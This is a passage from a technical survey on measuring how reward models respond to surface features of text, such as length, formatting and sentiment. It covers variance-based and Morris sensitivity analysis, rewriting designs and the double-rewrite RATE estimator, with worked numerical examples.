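| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 | E | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | B | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | L | 1 |

With R trajectories, the auditor has R elementary effects for each feature and summarises them in three numbers.

The mean gives the average direction and size of the effect. It is 2 for length, 1 for bullets and 0 for emojis. Unlike a Sobol index, it has a sign, and its unit is reward points per unit of the feature.

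The mean of the absolute values measures how much the feature matters, regardless of direction. In the example, the mean absolute value equals the mean because no effect is negative. If the reward were LB, the elementary effect of length would be +1 for answers with bullets and −1 for answers without them. The mean absolute value would be 1, but the mean would be zero, so an auditor who looked only at the mean would wrongly discard the feature.

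The standard deviation measures how much a feature's effect varies from one starting point to another. It is 1 for both length, whose effects are 3 and 1, and bullets, whose effects are 2 and 0. A standard deviation of zero means that the feature adds the same amount everywhere. A large one means that its effect is curved or that it interacts with other features, but the method doesn't distinguish between the two. Here each feature has only two values, so its effect can't be curved and the variation must come from an interaction. For word count, which can take many values, it could come from either.

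These eight scores happen to reproduce the exact means and standard deviations. Other random trajectories could have missed the variation, for instance if both had changed the length of a bulleted answer.

### How the two methods are related

For independent features with two equally likely values coded −1 and +1, the Morris statistics and the variance of the reward determine the Sobol indices. A feature's first-order index is the square of its mean elementary effect divided by the variance of the reward. Its total index is the sum of the squared mean and the squared standard deviation of its elementary effects, divided by the same variance. The total index is therefore larger when the feature's effect varies with the values of the other features. For length, the first-order index is 2²/6 ≈ 0.67 and the total index is (2² + 1²)/6 ≈ 0.83. For bullets, they are 1²/6 ≈ 0.17 and (1² + 1²)/6 ≈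 0.33.

When inputs can take more than two values, elementary effects are less closely related to the total index. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) surveys results that bound the total index above and below using averages of derivatives, which are closely related to elementary effects. These bounds can be too wide to help. In the metal-strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim obtained an upper bound of 1.6 for the most important input, although a total index can't exceed 1. But the same 200 runs were enough to correctly rule out two inputs that have no effect.

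In practice, Morris screening and variance decomposition often rank inputs similarly. Francom and Nachtsheim also ran Morris screening on the metal-strength model, using 44 evaluations. It identified input 6 as the most influential, followed by input 3 and, to a lesser extent, input 7. The variance decomposition gave these three inputs first-order indices of about 70%, 10% and 5%. Its largest interaction was between inputs 3 and 6, which also had the most variable effects in the Morris screening. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018), a study of blood flow in the lungs, used Morris screening because of earlier evidence that it agrees well with total indices.

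### The range of each feature

Both methods measure the reward model over the range that the auditor chose. If the answers in the example differed half as much in length, so that L took the values −0.5 and +0.5, the variance due to length would fall from 4 to 1, and its first-order index from 0.67 to 0.44. The index for bullets would rise from 0.17 to 0.44, even though the reward model had not changed. The mean elementary effect of length would still be 2 points per unit. Reporting it alongside the indices therefore helps to separate how strongly the model responds to a feature from how much the feature varies.

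Elementary effects depend on the step size the analyst chooses. Razavi and colleagues note that analysts generally overlook this choice, although it can change the results profoundly. For example, the average change in reward per added bullet point may be very different when going from zero to one than when going from one to ten.

Varying the inputs over a wide range can make the resulting importance ranking worse. Fel and colleagues tested their method on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They ranked the words in each review by importance, deleted the top-ranked ones and measured how well the classifier still performed, so a lower score meant a better ranking. Ranking words by total indices scored 0.662, while ranking them by removing one word at a time scored 0.531. The random settings used to compute the total indices had deleted half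 the words on average, often including words that supported the verdict. When Fel and colleagues deleted far fewer words at a time, the score improved to 0.527. The first ranking described how the classifier behaves on badly damaged reviews, which did little to explain its verdict on an intact one.

### When to screen first

Morris screening with k features and R trajectories requires R(k + 1) evaluations, which is 420 for 20 features and 20 trajectories. A variance decomposition with N = 1,000 requires 22,000, about 52 times as many. With only 420 evaluations, the decomposition could use only N = 19. If the 20 features were L, B, E and 17 others with no effect, the total index of length would then have a standard error of about 0.28, too large to be of much use. With the same 420 evaluations, Morris screening would estimate the mean effect of length as 2, with a standard error of about 0.22.

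It therefore often makes sense to screen all the features first and decompose the variance only for those that matter. Iooss and Lemaître screened the flood model with five trajectories, or 45 runs, and found that three of its eight inputs had no influence. They fixed those three at typical values and decomposed the variance over the other five. If screening reduced 20 features to 4, a decomposition with N = 1,000 would take 6,000 evaluations, and the two stages together would take 6,420 instead of 22,000. The approach relies on what Razavi and colleagues call the sparsity of factors, the rule of thumb that only a few inputs usually have a significant influence on a given output.

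Even if screening eliminates nothing, it adds only about 2% to the computation needed for the full decomposition. The main risk is discarding a feature that matters, an error that Barbedienne and colleagues point out would carry over into every later analysis. Bullets have no effect on short answers in the example, so the auditor would wrongly drop them if every trajectory changed the bullets of a short answer. The chance of this is 1 in 16 with four trajectories and about one in a million with 20. Features that matter only in rare combinations are harder to catch. If a bonus for bullets required three other features to be present, 10 trajectories would miss it 26% of the time and 20 would miss it 7% of the time. Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation of 4 to 10 trajectories, which is risky for a model with interactions like these. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a variant that runs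 extra trajectories on the features the auditor is about to drop because they look unimportant.

An auditor who only needs to know which features to examine further can stop after screening. When there are few features and each evaluation takes little compute, going straight to the variance decomposition is simpler and safer. *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* (Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni, 2009) presents a design for cases in between. It screens inputs when the sample is small, and with a large enough sample the same runs also give accurate variance-based indices.

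## Applying global sensitivity analysis to text scored by a reward model

To compute Sobol indices or elementary effects for a reward model, an auditor needs a way to vary one feature of a text while controlling the others. A written response has no separate settings for features such as length and tone, unlike a flood simulation, where an engineer can set the height of the dyke to any value. The auditor can use a rewriter to produce versions of each response with chosen combinations of features. Alternatively, the auditor can measure the features of existing responses and analyse a statistical model fitted to them, or delete and replace parts of the text.

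As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a Sobol or Morris analysis of a reward model's surface features. The closest work on reward models, *Patterning in Practice* (2026), measured features such as character count and the number of words in capitals in 74,508 preference pairs, but analysed them with correlations. So evidence on how well the three options work has to come from engineering and from studies of other language models, including LLM judges.

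### Rewriting responses in a factorial design

In a full factorial design, the rewriter writes one version of each response for every combination of feature levels. For example, length, bullets and emojis at two levels each give eight versions. With all eight scores, the auditor can compute every sensitivity index directly from its definition, without random sampling. A feature's index is the share of the reward's variance, among versions of the same response, that comes from setting that feature. If the rewriter changes only what the design specifies, the index measures reliance in the sense of the feature's effect on the reward.

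A factorial design can separate features that normally occur together. When an LLM judge compares two texts, the one shown first usually carries the label A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the label. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) varies position and label independently to separate the two effects. It also tests whether judges respond to claims about what earlier readers preferred, and includes a control that leaves the claim unspecified to measure the effect of the added format alone. The equivalent control for a rewriter is a text it has rephrased without changing any of the features under study.

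Changing one feature at a time takes fewer versions of a text but misses interactions. *BiAxisBias* (2026), which measures bias in language models, mainly uses 18 conditions that change one factor at a time. To look for interactions, it also tests every combination of three tasks, two perspectives, two roles and two sentiments, with 33,600 responses from seven models. The largest two-way interaction was between task and sentiment, ranging in size from 0.019 to 0.113 across the models.

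Rewriting adds noise to the scores. If an auditor asks twice for a long answer with bullets, the rewriter will produce two different answers, and the reward model will probably score them differently. In the example from the previous section, the exact total indices were 0.83 for length, 0.33 for bullets and 0 for emojis. Suppose differences in wording add noise with a variance of 1 to every score. The total variance rises from 6 to 7, and the variance that remains when all features but one are fixed also rises by 1. The two-matrix scheme would then give total indices of 0.86, 0.43 and 0.14. Emojis would seem to matter, and since their first-order index is still zero, the auditor would wrongly conclude that they interact with other features.

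An auditor can correct for this noise by requesting some versions twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance of the noise, which the auditor can then subtract. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive language models are to the wording of prompts, similarly separates the variance due to the test item, the wording and the individual run. Where it doesn't separate out the variance due to the run, it treats the share for wording as an upper bound. Repeated requests don't reveal systematic errors, such as a rewriter always making an answer more formal when it adds bullets.

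Each added two-level feature doubles the number of versions of a response. For 200 responses, four features require 3,200 rewrites and ten require 204,800. With many features, it makes more sense to start with Morris screening. For 20 features, each Morris trajectory takes 21 rewrites of a single response. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) notes that Morris used three or four trajectories and that later authors have discussed 10 to 50, which would take 210 to 1,050 rewrites per response.

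### Fitting a surrogate to existing text

An auditor who already has scored responses can avoid rewriting them by fitting a surrogate model that predicts the score from their measured features, then computing Sobol indices from the surrogate. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) fitted a surrogate to 2,000 simulated wheel designs and estimated the indices from 40,000 samples of it. The wheel's outer radius had the strongest effect. Because Sobol indices don't show whether an effect is positive or negative, the paper also plotted the surrogate's predictions as one parameter changed and the others stayed at observed values. Performance peaked at a radius of about 9 to 12 centimetres. The same kind of plot for a reward model could show whether the reward keeps rising with response length or starts to fall.

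Existing text contains only the combinations of features that someone has written. If the auditor varies length and bullets independently in the surrogate, some samples will represent 30-word answers with ten bullet points, and the surrogate will predict rewards for them despite having no data on such answers. Sampling only combinations that occur in the text avoids this, but then the features are correlated and the variance no longer divides cleanly among individual features and their interactions. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) handles correlated features with four indices per feature, which differ in whether they count interactions and whether they count influence through correlated features.

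The indices describe the surrogate, whichever inputs the auditor samples. They measure reliance in the associational sense, because the surrogate learned from text in which longer answers may also contain more facts. They also leave out the part of the reward that the surrogate can't predict. If the surrogate explains 30% of the reward's variance and length has an index of 0.67, length accounts for only about 20% of the reward's variance on that text.

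The share of the reward that surface features explain can vary a lot between settings. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regressed rewards on a judge's harmfulness score and on surface features such as hedging phrases, formatting and length. In some training environments, the surface features explained a sizeable part of what the harmfulness score left unexplained. In another, the text predicted little of the reward.

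With few data points, many different surrogates fit about equally well. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes how to account for this by computing the sensitivity indices for many plausible surrogates, which gives a range of values for each index.

The nearest published use of the Morris and Sobol methods on features of text is *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (Jiang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Jiang, Lai and colleagues studied models that find the names of people, places and other entities in tweets. They drew 23 subsets from a training set and described each by six structural features, including redundancy, vocabulary diversity and information density (roughly the share of words that belong to an entity). They then trained two kinds of model on every subset and measured how well each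 model found entities.

Information density correlated with performance at 0.80 for one model and 0.77 for the other, while no other feature had a correlation above 0.37 in absolute value. Information density also had by far the most prominent elementary effects in the Morris analysis. In the Sobol analysis, it was the only feature with a significant first-order index for both models, and the other five seemed to act mainly through interactions.

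That last finding is weaker than it looks. The Sobol sampling scheme needs the model's performance at many chosen combinations of the six features, which 23 subsets can't provide, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they filled the gap. *A Mechanistic Study on the Impact of Entity Degree Distribution* (2025), which shares two authors with their later paper, fitted a regression model to 50 samples and ran the Sobol analysis on that model. If Jiang and colleagues did the same, a regression model with a constant, six linear terms and all 15 pairwise interactions would have 22 coefficients to estimate from 23 points. The apparent interactions could then come largely from the choice of regression model.

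The features in this study describe whole training sets, so a sensitivity index measures how the makeup of the data affects a trained model. For a reward model, the inputs would be features of single responses, and an auditor could easily have thousands of data points. The 74,508 pairs in *Patterning in Practice* would be more than enough.

### Deleting or replacing parts of the text

Fel and colleagues applied Sobol indices to film reviews in 2021, treating each word of a single review as an input that could be present or deleted. A word's index is the share of variance in the classifier's score for that review that depends on whether the word is present. The indices show which parts of one text produce its score, but not whether the classifier relies on a feature across texts.

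As the previous section described, deleting half the words at a time gave poor rankings for BERT. An LSTM, an older type of network, showed the same pattern. On a measure where lower is better, ranking words by total index scored 0.523, slightly better than four gradient-based methods (0.529 to 0.541) but worse than removing one word at a time (0.440).

To audit a surface feature this way, an auditor would treat all the spans that make it up as a single input. A short program could delete every emoji, every bold marker or every hedging phrase in a response, alone or in combination. Five such features would give 32 versions of each response without a rewriter. The method doesn't work for length, because deleting sentences also deletes content, or for tone, because tone depends on the wording of the whole response.

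Replacing a part can give a very different result from deleting it. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares the two on the internal components of language models. The researchers used 500 pairs of prompts per task and either set one component's output to zero or replaced it with that component's output from the other prompt in the pair. For each intervention, they computed half the average squared change in the model's output and divided it by the output's ordinary variance, as in the formula for the total index.

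On a factual recall task, the early component that mattered most under swapping had an index more than twice as high under swapping as under deletion. Three standard measures of importance ranked it only 9th, 11th and 13th of 24 components. The index also depended on the replacement. It was 0.214 when the two prompts had different subjects and asked about different relations, such as citizenship or ownership, but 0.081 when they asked about the same relation. This suggests that the component carries information about the kind of fact requested.

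An auditor who wants to test how much the opening sentence of a response affects its reward can delete the sentence or replace it with the opening of another response to the same prompt. Deletion tests whether the reward depends on having an opening at all, while replacement tests whether it depends on which opening the response has.

Deletion can also produce text unlike anything the reward model normally scores. Guo and colleagues treat an estimated total index above 1 as a warning sign of this kind of problem, because a true total index cannot exceed 1. For example, if deletion lowers every score by 3 points and the scores normally have a variance of 1, the formula gives an estimate of 3²/2 = 4.5.

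### What each design costs

The table gives the approximate cost of auditing 200 responses, except in the rows for Morris screening and the surrogate.

| Design | Rewrites | Scoring runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full factorial, 4 features | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Morris screening, 20 features, 20 trajectories | 420 | 420 |
| Surrogate, 10 existing responses to each of 200 prompts | 0 | 2,000 |
| Deleting 5 kinds of marks in every combination | 0 | 6,400 |
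| Sobol masking of 40 sentences per response, N = 32 | 0 | 268,800 |

Rewriting a response takes far more computation than scoring it, because the rewriter generates text one token at a time, while the reward model processes the whole response in one pass. The number of rewrites an auditor can generate therefore usually limits the audit. First screening features on existing scores saves the most computation, since the screening needs no rewrites.

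### Prompt type as a factor

Bullet points suit instructions for changing a tyre better than they suit a letter of condolence, and a reward model may have learned the difference. Suppose half the prompts ask for instructions (T = +1) and half ask for letters (T = −1), and the reward is T times B, with B = +1 for bullets and −1 for no bullets:

| | No bullets | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1 | −1 |
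| Instructions | −1 | 1 |

This reward has the same form as the reward LB from the previous section, with prompt type in place of length, so bullets again have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

An auditor who averages the scores over all prompts before the analysis will miss the effect of bullets. Responses with and without bullets both average 0, which leaves no variance to explain. To detect the effect, the auditor has to include prompt type as an input.

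The first-order index also depends on the mix of prompts. If three quarters of them ask for instructions, responses with bullets score 0.5 on average and those without bullets score −0.5, which gives a first-order index of 0.25. If all of them ask for instructions, the first-order index is 1. The total index is 1 in all three cases.

Conjoint experiments, which are common in marketing and political science, have the same problem. Participants choose between products or candidates whose attributes the researcher has randomised. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the usual measure, the average marginal component effect, as the average change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes. This average is taken over the joint distribution of the other attributes, so changing that distribution can change the effect. *Using Machine Learning to Test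 Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an effect close to zero doesn't show that an attribute has little total influence.

The arbitrary baseline of each prompt can distort the indices. If every score for instructions were 3 points higher and every score for letters 3 points lower, the variance of the reward would rise from 1 to 10, and the total index of bullets would fall from 1 to 0.1. The auditor should therefore centre the scores within each prompt before computing the indices, as for a regression. This comparison is fair in a full factorial design because every prompt has the same set of versions. Prompt type then has a first-order index of zero and contributes to the variance only through its interactions with other features.

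Each prompt type also needs several prompts. With only one request for instructions and one for a letter, the effect of any other difference between the two prompts would look like an effect of prompt type.

Variance decompositions of LLM judges suggest that such interactions are common. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) analysed 1.07 million scores that four judges gave under nine prompting strategies in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance, the strategy 1.2%, and the interaction between them 5.6%. For instance, writing the instructions in the language of the text raised one judge's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32, so averaging over the two judges would hide most of the effect.

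### How the chosen levels fix the answer

A factorial design tests each feature at a few chosen levels, such as one word count for short answers and another for long ones. If a reward model stops rewarding length after 300 words, an auditor who compares answers of 300 and 600 words will find a sensitivity index of 0 for length.

The effect of extra text on a score depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 LLM judges on short statements and on the same statements with an added clause that sounded authoritative but had no content. Several judges, including GPT-4o-mini, favoured the longer versions, but padding with obvious filler lowered the scores. An audit that used only one kind of added text would therefore have found either a bonus or a penalty for length, depending on which kind it used.

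In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the largest verbosity bias among the 21 judges was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. This number isn't directly comparable with those from the first study, which uses a different scale. *Reliability without Validity* also cautions that its result rests on a single rubric and one fixed way of measuring differences in length.

The choice of texts can matter just as much. In Mehrabi and colleagues' translation data, language explained 32.5% of the variance in scores, but 3.0% when they left out one of the three datasets. That dataset was the only one with machine translations, whose quality differed between languages. The other two contained human reference translations, which mostly received high scores, so language had little variation to explain.

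An auditor who wants to know how a reward model will score a particular language model's responses can base each feature's levels on those responses. For example, "short" and "long" could be the 10th and 90th percentiles of the lengths of the language model's responses to the same prompt. This keeps the versions realistic, though it misses rewards for lengths that the language model rarely produces now but might produce after training. Testing a wider range as well would show whether the results change.

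Some combinations of feature levels are impossible. A 30-word answer can't contain a ten-item list with a full sentence in each item, so a design that combines short answers with long lists includes texts the rewriter can't produce. The auditor has to narrow the range of one feature or define one relative to the other, for example as the share of the text that is in a list.

### When a small index matters

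A feature that explains little of the variance in scores can still change many choices between responses. Xie and Alanwar (*Judged in Company*, 2026) studied language models that grade 25 items in a single prompt. They varied the order of the other items, the position of the item being graded and the set of items that shared the prompt, and used a Sobol decomposition to separate their effects. On two of their tasks, judging harmful comments and grading short answers, placing the items in new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the five main models' decisions. Yet agreement with human labels, on a standard measure, was hardly different from when each item was graded alone.

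They explain this with a model in which a decision depends on whether a normally distributed score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is at the median, a factor that contributes 1% of the variance changes 4.5% of the decisions when it takes a new random value. A factor that contributes 10% changes 14.4%. For small shares of the variance, the number of changed decisions grows with the square root of the share.

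The same calculation applies when a reward model compares pairs of responses, if the gaps between their scores are normally distributed around zero. If a surface feature accounts for 1% of the variance in these gaps, redrawing its values at random would reverse about one preference in 22.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, show that the choice of output can reverse the ranking of the factors. They had five language models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales, then measured how much the ratings changed from one scale to another. The type of scale change explained 40.3% of the variation in how far the ratings moved, and the task explained 29.7%. When they counted how often a text moved to a different category, such as from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic", the type of scale change explained 8.9% of the variation, the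 task 58.9% and the interaction between the two 16.0%.

An auditor should choose which output to analyze based on how developers will use the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the output should be the score itself, because the size of the gaps between scores matters. For best-of-N selection, it is better to measure how often changing a feature changes which response wins.

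## Rewriting responses to change one feature at a time

Suppose an auditor has a rewriter turn a paragraph into a list, then scores both versions with the reward model. If nothing else has changed, any difference in score must come from the list format.

Counterfactual pairs like this one directly test whether changing the feature changes the score. A regression can adjust only for features the auditor has measured, and nobody can list everything that distinguishes long answers from short ones. The two responses in a perfect pair differ only in the feature, so the auditor doesn't need such a list. The method also works for features that never occur in the collected responses. It requires only the reward model's scores, and anyone who doubts a result can read the pairs.

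Formatting is the easiest feature to change on its own, because a short program can strip the markup without changing the words. *SteerRM* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown (a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists) and one in plain text. It measures the bias on a prompt as the score of the Markdown version minus the score of the plain one. Changing tone, length or vagueness requires rewriting the response, which usually changes other features too.

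### The average effect of a feature

For each response, write $Y(1)$ for the version with the feature and $Y(0)$ for the version without it, identical in every other respect. The average effect of the feature on the reward, which statisticians call the average treatment effect, is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(Y(1)) - r(Y(0))\right].$$

Only one of the two versions exists in the dataset, so the rewriter has to supply the other. The same average can also cover just the responses that already have the feature (W = 1) or just those that lack it (W = 0):

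$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(Y(1)) - r(Y(0)) \mid W = 1\right], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(Y(1)) - r(Y(0)) \mid W = 0\right].$$

In the sensitivity analysis example, bullets added 4 points to a long answer and nothing to a short one. Suppose half of all answers have bullets, and 80% of those with bullets are long, compared with 20% of those without. Removing the bullets from the answers that have them would lower their scores by 3.2 points on average, which is the ATT. Adding bullets to the others would raise their scores by 0.8 points on average, which is the ATU. The average effect across all answers is 2 points. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without bullets gives 4.4 points, because that difference includes the reward for length.

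The ATT measures how much reward the feature adds to existing responses that have it. The ATU measures how much reward a language model could gain by adding the feature to responses that lack it, which matters more to an auditor worried about what the model will learn to exploit in training.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to rewrite responses by changing one feature and nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos too. One misspelled film review, which began "It wsa great", scored −7.6 with the reward model FsfairX. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, it also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. An auditor comparing these scores would conclude that opening with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

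A little algebra shows when this error matters. Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the feature and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. The other part, $b$, depends on what the rewriter may alter by accident, such as spelling. Write $b_0$ for its value in the original and $b_1$ for its value after one rewrite. Then

$$\text{score after adding the feature} - \text{original score} = \text{effect} + (b_1 - b_0).$$

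For a response that already has the feature, the auditor subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's, so the error is $b_0 - b_1$ instead. If responses with and without the feature are equally common and equally untidy, the two errors cancel in the overall average. They don't cancel if, for example, the responses with the feature contain more typos.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, removes this error by never using the score of the original:

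1. Label each response as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Have the rewriter switch the feature to its opposite value.
3. Have the rewriter switch it back.
4. Score both rewritten texts and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.

Write $y^{0}$ for a response after the rewriter has removed the feature and $y^{01}$ for the same response after the rewriter has put it back. For responses that started without the feature, the corresponding texts are $y^{1}$ and $y^{10}$. If $n_1$ responses start with the feature and $n_0$ start without it, the estimates are

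$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\left[r(y_i^{01}) - r(y_i^{0})\right], \qquad \widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\left[r(y_i^{1}) - r(y_i^{10})\right],$$

and the estimated ATE is their average, weighted by $n_1$ and $n_0$.

Reber and colleagues give a small example using two film reviews. The feature is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward.

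| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. With single rewrites, the first review gives −2.0 and the second gives 0, for an average of −1.0. With double rewrites, the first gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and the second gives −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, so the average is −0.05.

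The second review also shows how a rewriter's unwanted changes cancel out. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review start with a vowel, and the second rewrite changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". The added "ex" appears in both of the texts being compared.

In the algebra above, the error becomes $b_1 - b_2$, where $b_2$ is the value of the accidental part after the second rewrite. This error averages zero under two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes can vary, but they must follow the same distribution whether it is adding or removing the feature. Their contribution to the reward must also simply add to that of everything else. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and some standard technical conditions, all three estimates are correct on average and converge on the true values as the number of responses grows. They present the proof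 as showing that imperfect rewrites can yield a causal estimate, not that a given rewriter meets the assumptions.

### Tests where the answer is known

To test the method, Reber and colleagues created artificial correlations in real datasets and checked whether its estimates of a feature's effect on the reward changed. The estimates should stay the same when only the mix of responses changes.

In the first test, they added typos only to IMDB film reviews that started with a vowel. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the plain comparison and the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

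The second test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model that classifies text as positive or negative. Length should hardly affect its score. Reber and colleagues started with about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were unrelated, then moved in steps to a sample where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain comparison attributed more and more of the score to length. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, while the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

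The third test estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, an open reward model. It used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated helpfulness and complexity separately. The true effect is unknown, but it should be positive and constant. The plain estimate grew as helpful responses became more likely to be complex. Both rewriting estimates stayed roughly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate was somewhat steadier.

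Most of the improvement in the last two tests therefore came from the first rewrite. The second made a large difference only in the test with typos, which Reber and colleagues had designed to expose the weakness of a single rewrite. Real data can expose the same weakness, though. Forum posts vary a lot in how tidy they are, and short ones may well be less tidy than long ones.

### The gap on real reward models

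Reber and colleagues then compared the plain and double-rewrite estimates for several leading reward models. The plain estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that much of what people call length bias may come from how it has been measured.

Their published samples include eight answers from ELI5, a dataset of simple explanations from an internet forum, with ArmoRM's scores for each version. The scores range from about 0.08 to 0.17. Working out the effect of length from them gives:

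| Estimate | Four long originals | Four short originals | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | | | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's reliance on length, but they show how the estimates can differ. When GPT-4o lengthened the four short answers, their average score rose from 0.109 to 0.138. When it shortened them again, the average fell only to 0.134. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the first rewrite. For example, one of the originals was a post about video games written without capital letters, and GPT-4o tidied it up while lengthening it.

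The correction can also change how reward models compare with each other. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to fix several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to the double-rewrite estimates, the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

A small estimated effect of length is hard to interpret because the instruction asks for a longer or shorter answer but doesn't specify by how much. If the rewriter adds only a few words, even a reward model that strongly favours length will give both versions similar scores. Reporting the average word count of each version would let readers convert the effect into points per hundred words.

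Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to test four open reward models and three LLM judges, with 100 questions for each of five features. They began with ordinary responses and had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to reduce that feature. Their results therefore measure the effect of adding a feature, not of removing one already present.

They counted how often the exaggerated version won instead of averaging the change in score. The longer version won 60.1% of the time, and the LLM judges chose the more flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A win rate is easy to understand and doesn't depend on a reward model's scale, but it counts a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 3. It is also imprecise. With one model and 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 60% is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected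 from a model with no preference.

### Errors that survive a second rewrite

Some unwanted changes are added and removed along with the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate a change in length with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version mentions jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, in much more technical language. A rewriter that shortens this version will probably remove the details and the jargon too. The difference between the two scores then includes the effects of length, detail and jargon, and rewriting twice doesn't separate them.

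Changing an answer's sentiment can also change whether it is right. One response in Reber and colleagues' samples listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares graduates to do. To make it negative, GPT-4o turned it into a list of what the degree can't do, and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making the answer positive again brought the score back to 0.109. In the double-rewrite estimate, the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites counts as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version was probably wrong as well as negative.

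Rewriting twice also fails when the feature interacts with something the rewriter changes. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 1 point for lists, but only in text without typos, and half of the original responses contain typos. The average effect of a list across all the original responses is 0.5 points. If the rewriter always fixes typos, none of the compared texts contain any, and the estimate is 1 point.

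The rewriter may also produce odd wording when the feature doesn't apply to a response. Reber and colleagues cite a neutral question about whether the user wants to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites for sentiment, the sizes had become "annoyingly the same" and the squares "frustratingly square". They recommend using only datasets in which the feature always makes sense. GPT-4o also tended to answer responses that were phrased as questions. When asked to make a clarifying question about "task rabbit" more positive, it explained what the service does, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. Reber and colleagues added an instruction not to answer questions.

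### Explaining single choices by counting flips

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) rewrite responses to investigate why a reward model preferred one to another. They change the responses along 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first identifies the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response around those words, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better.

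One example from Jiang and colleagues is a request for advice on passing a chemistry exam. The reward model prefers "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend" to a vague suggestion to read a book. Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" makes the preferred response less helpful and lowers its score, but the model still prefers it. Jiang and colleagues call this rewrite a semifactual. Replacing "practise with" with "copy from" instead makes the response less harmless, and the model then prefers the other one, so this rewrite is a counterfactual.

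They measure a reward model's sensitivity to each attribute by how often changing that attribute reverses the model's preference, and call this the preference flip rate. They drew 500 comparisons from each of three datasets and kept those on which three reward models from the OpenAssistant project agreed. All three models scored the same rewrites, so differences in their flip rates can't come from differences in the rewriting.

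The most informative result comes from a dataset about harmful requests that only one of the three reward models had trained on. When GPT-4o made the preferred responses worse, the other two models ranked the attributes similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The model trained on the dataset had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.10 with them. It was most sensitive to harmlessness, neutrality, the handling of private information and whether the response avoided answering. This fits the regression by Revel and colleagues, who found a much larger weight on harmlessness in the later of what appear to be the same two OpenAssistant models.

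Jiang and colleagues also found that the results depend on which response the rewriter changes. For each reward model and dataset, they compared the ranking of attributes from making preferred responses worse with the ranking from making rejected responses better. The correlations between the two rankings were only 0.03 to 0.49, so the attributes that mattered most in one case were often not the most important in the other.

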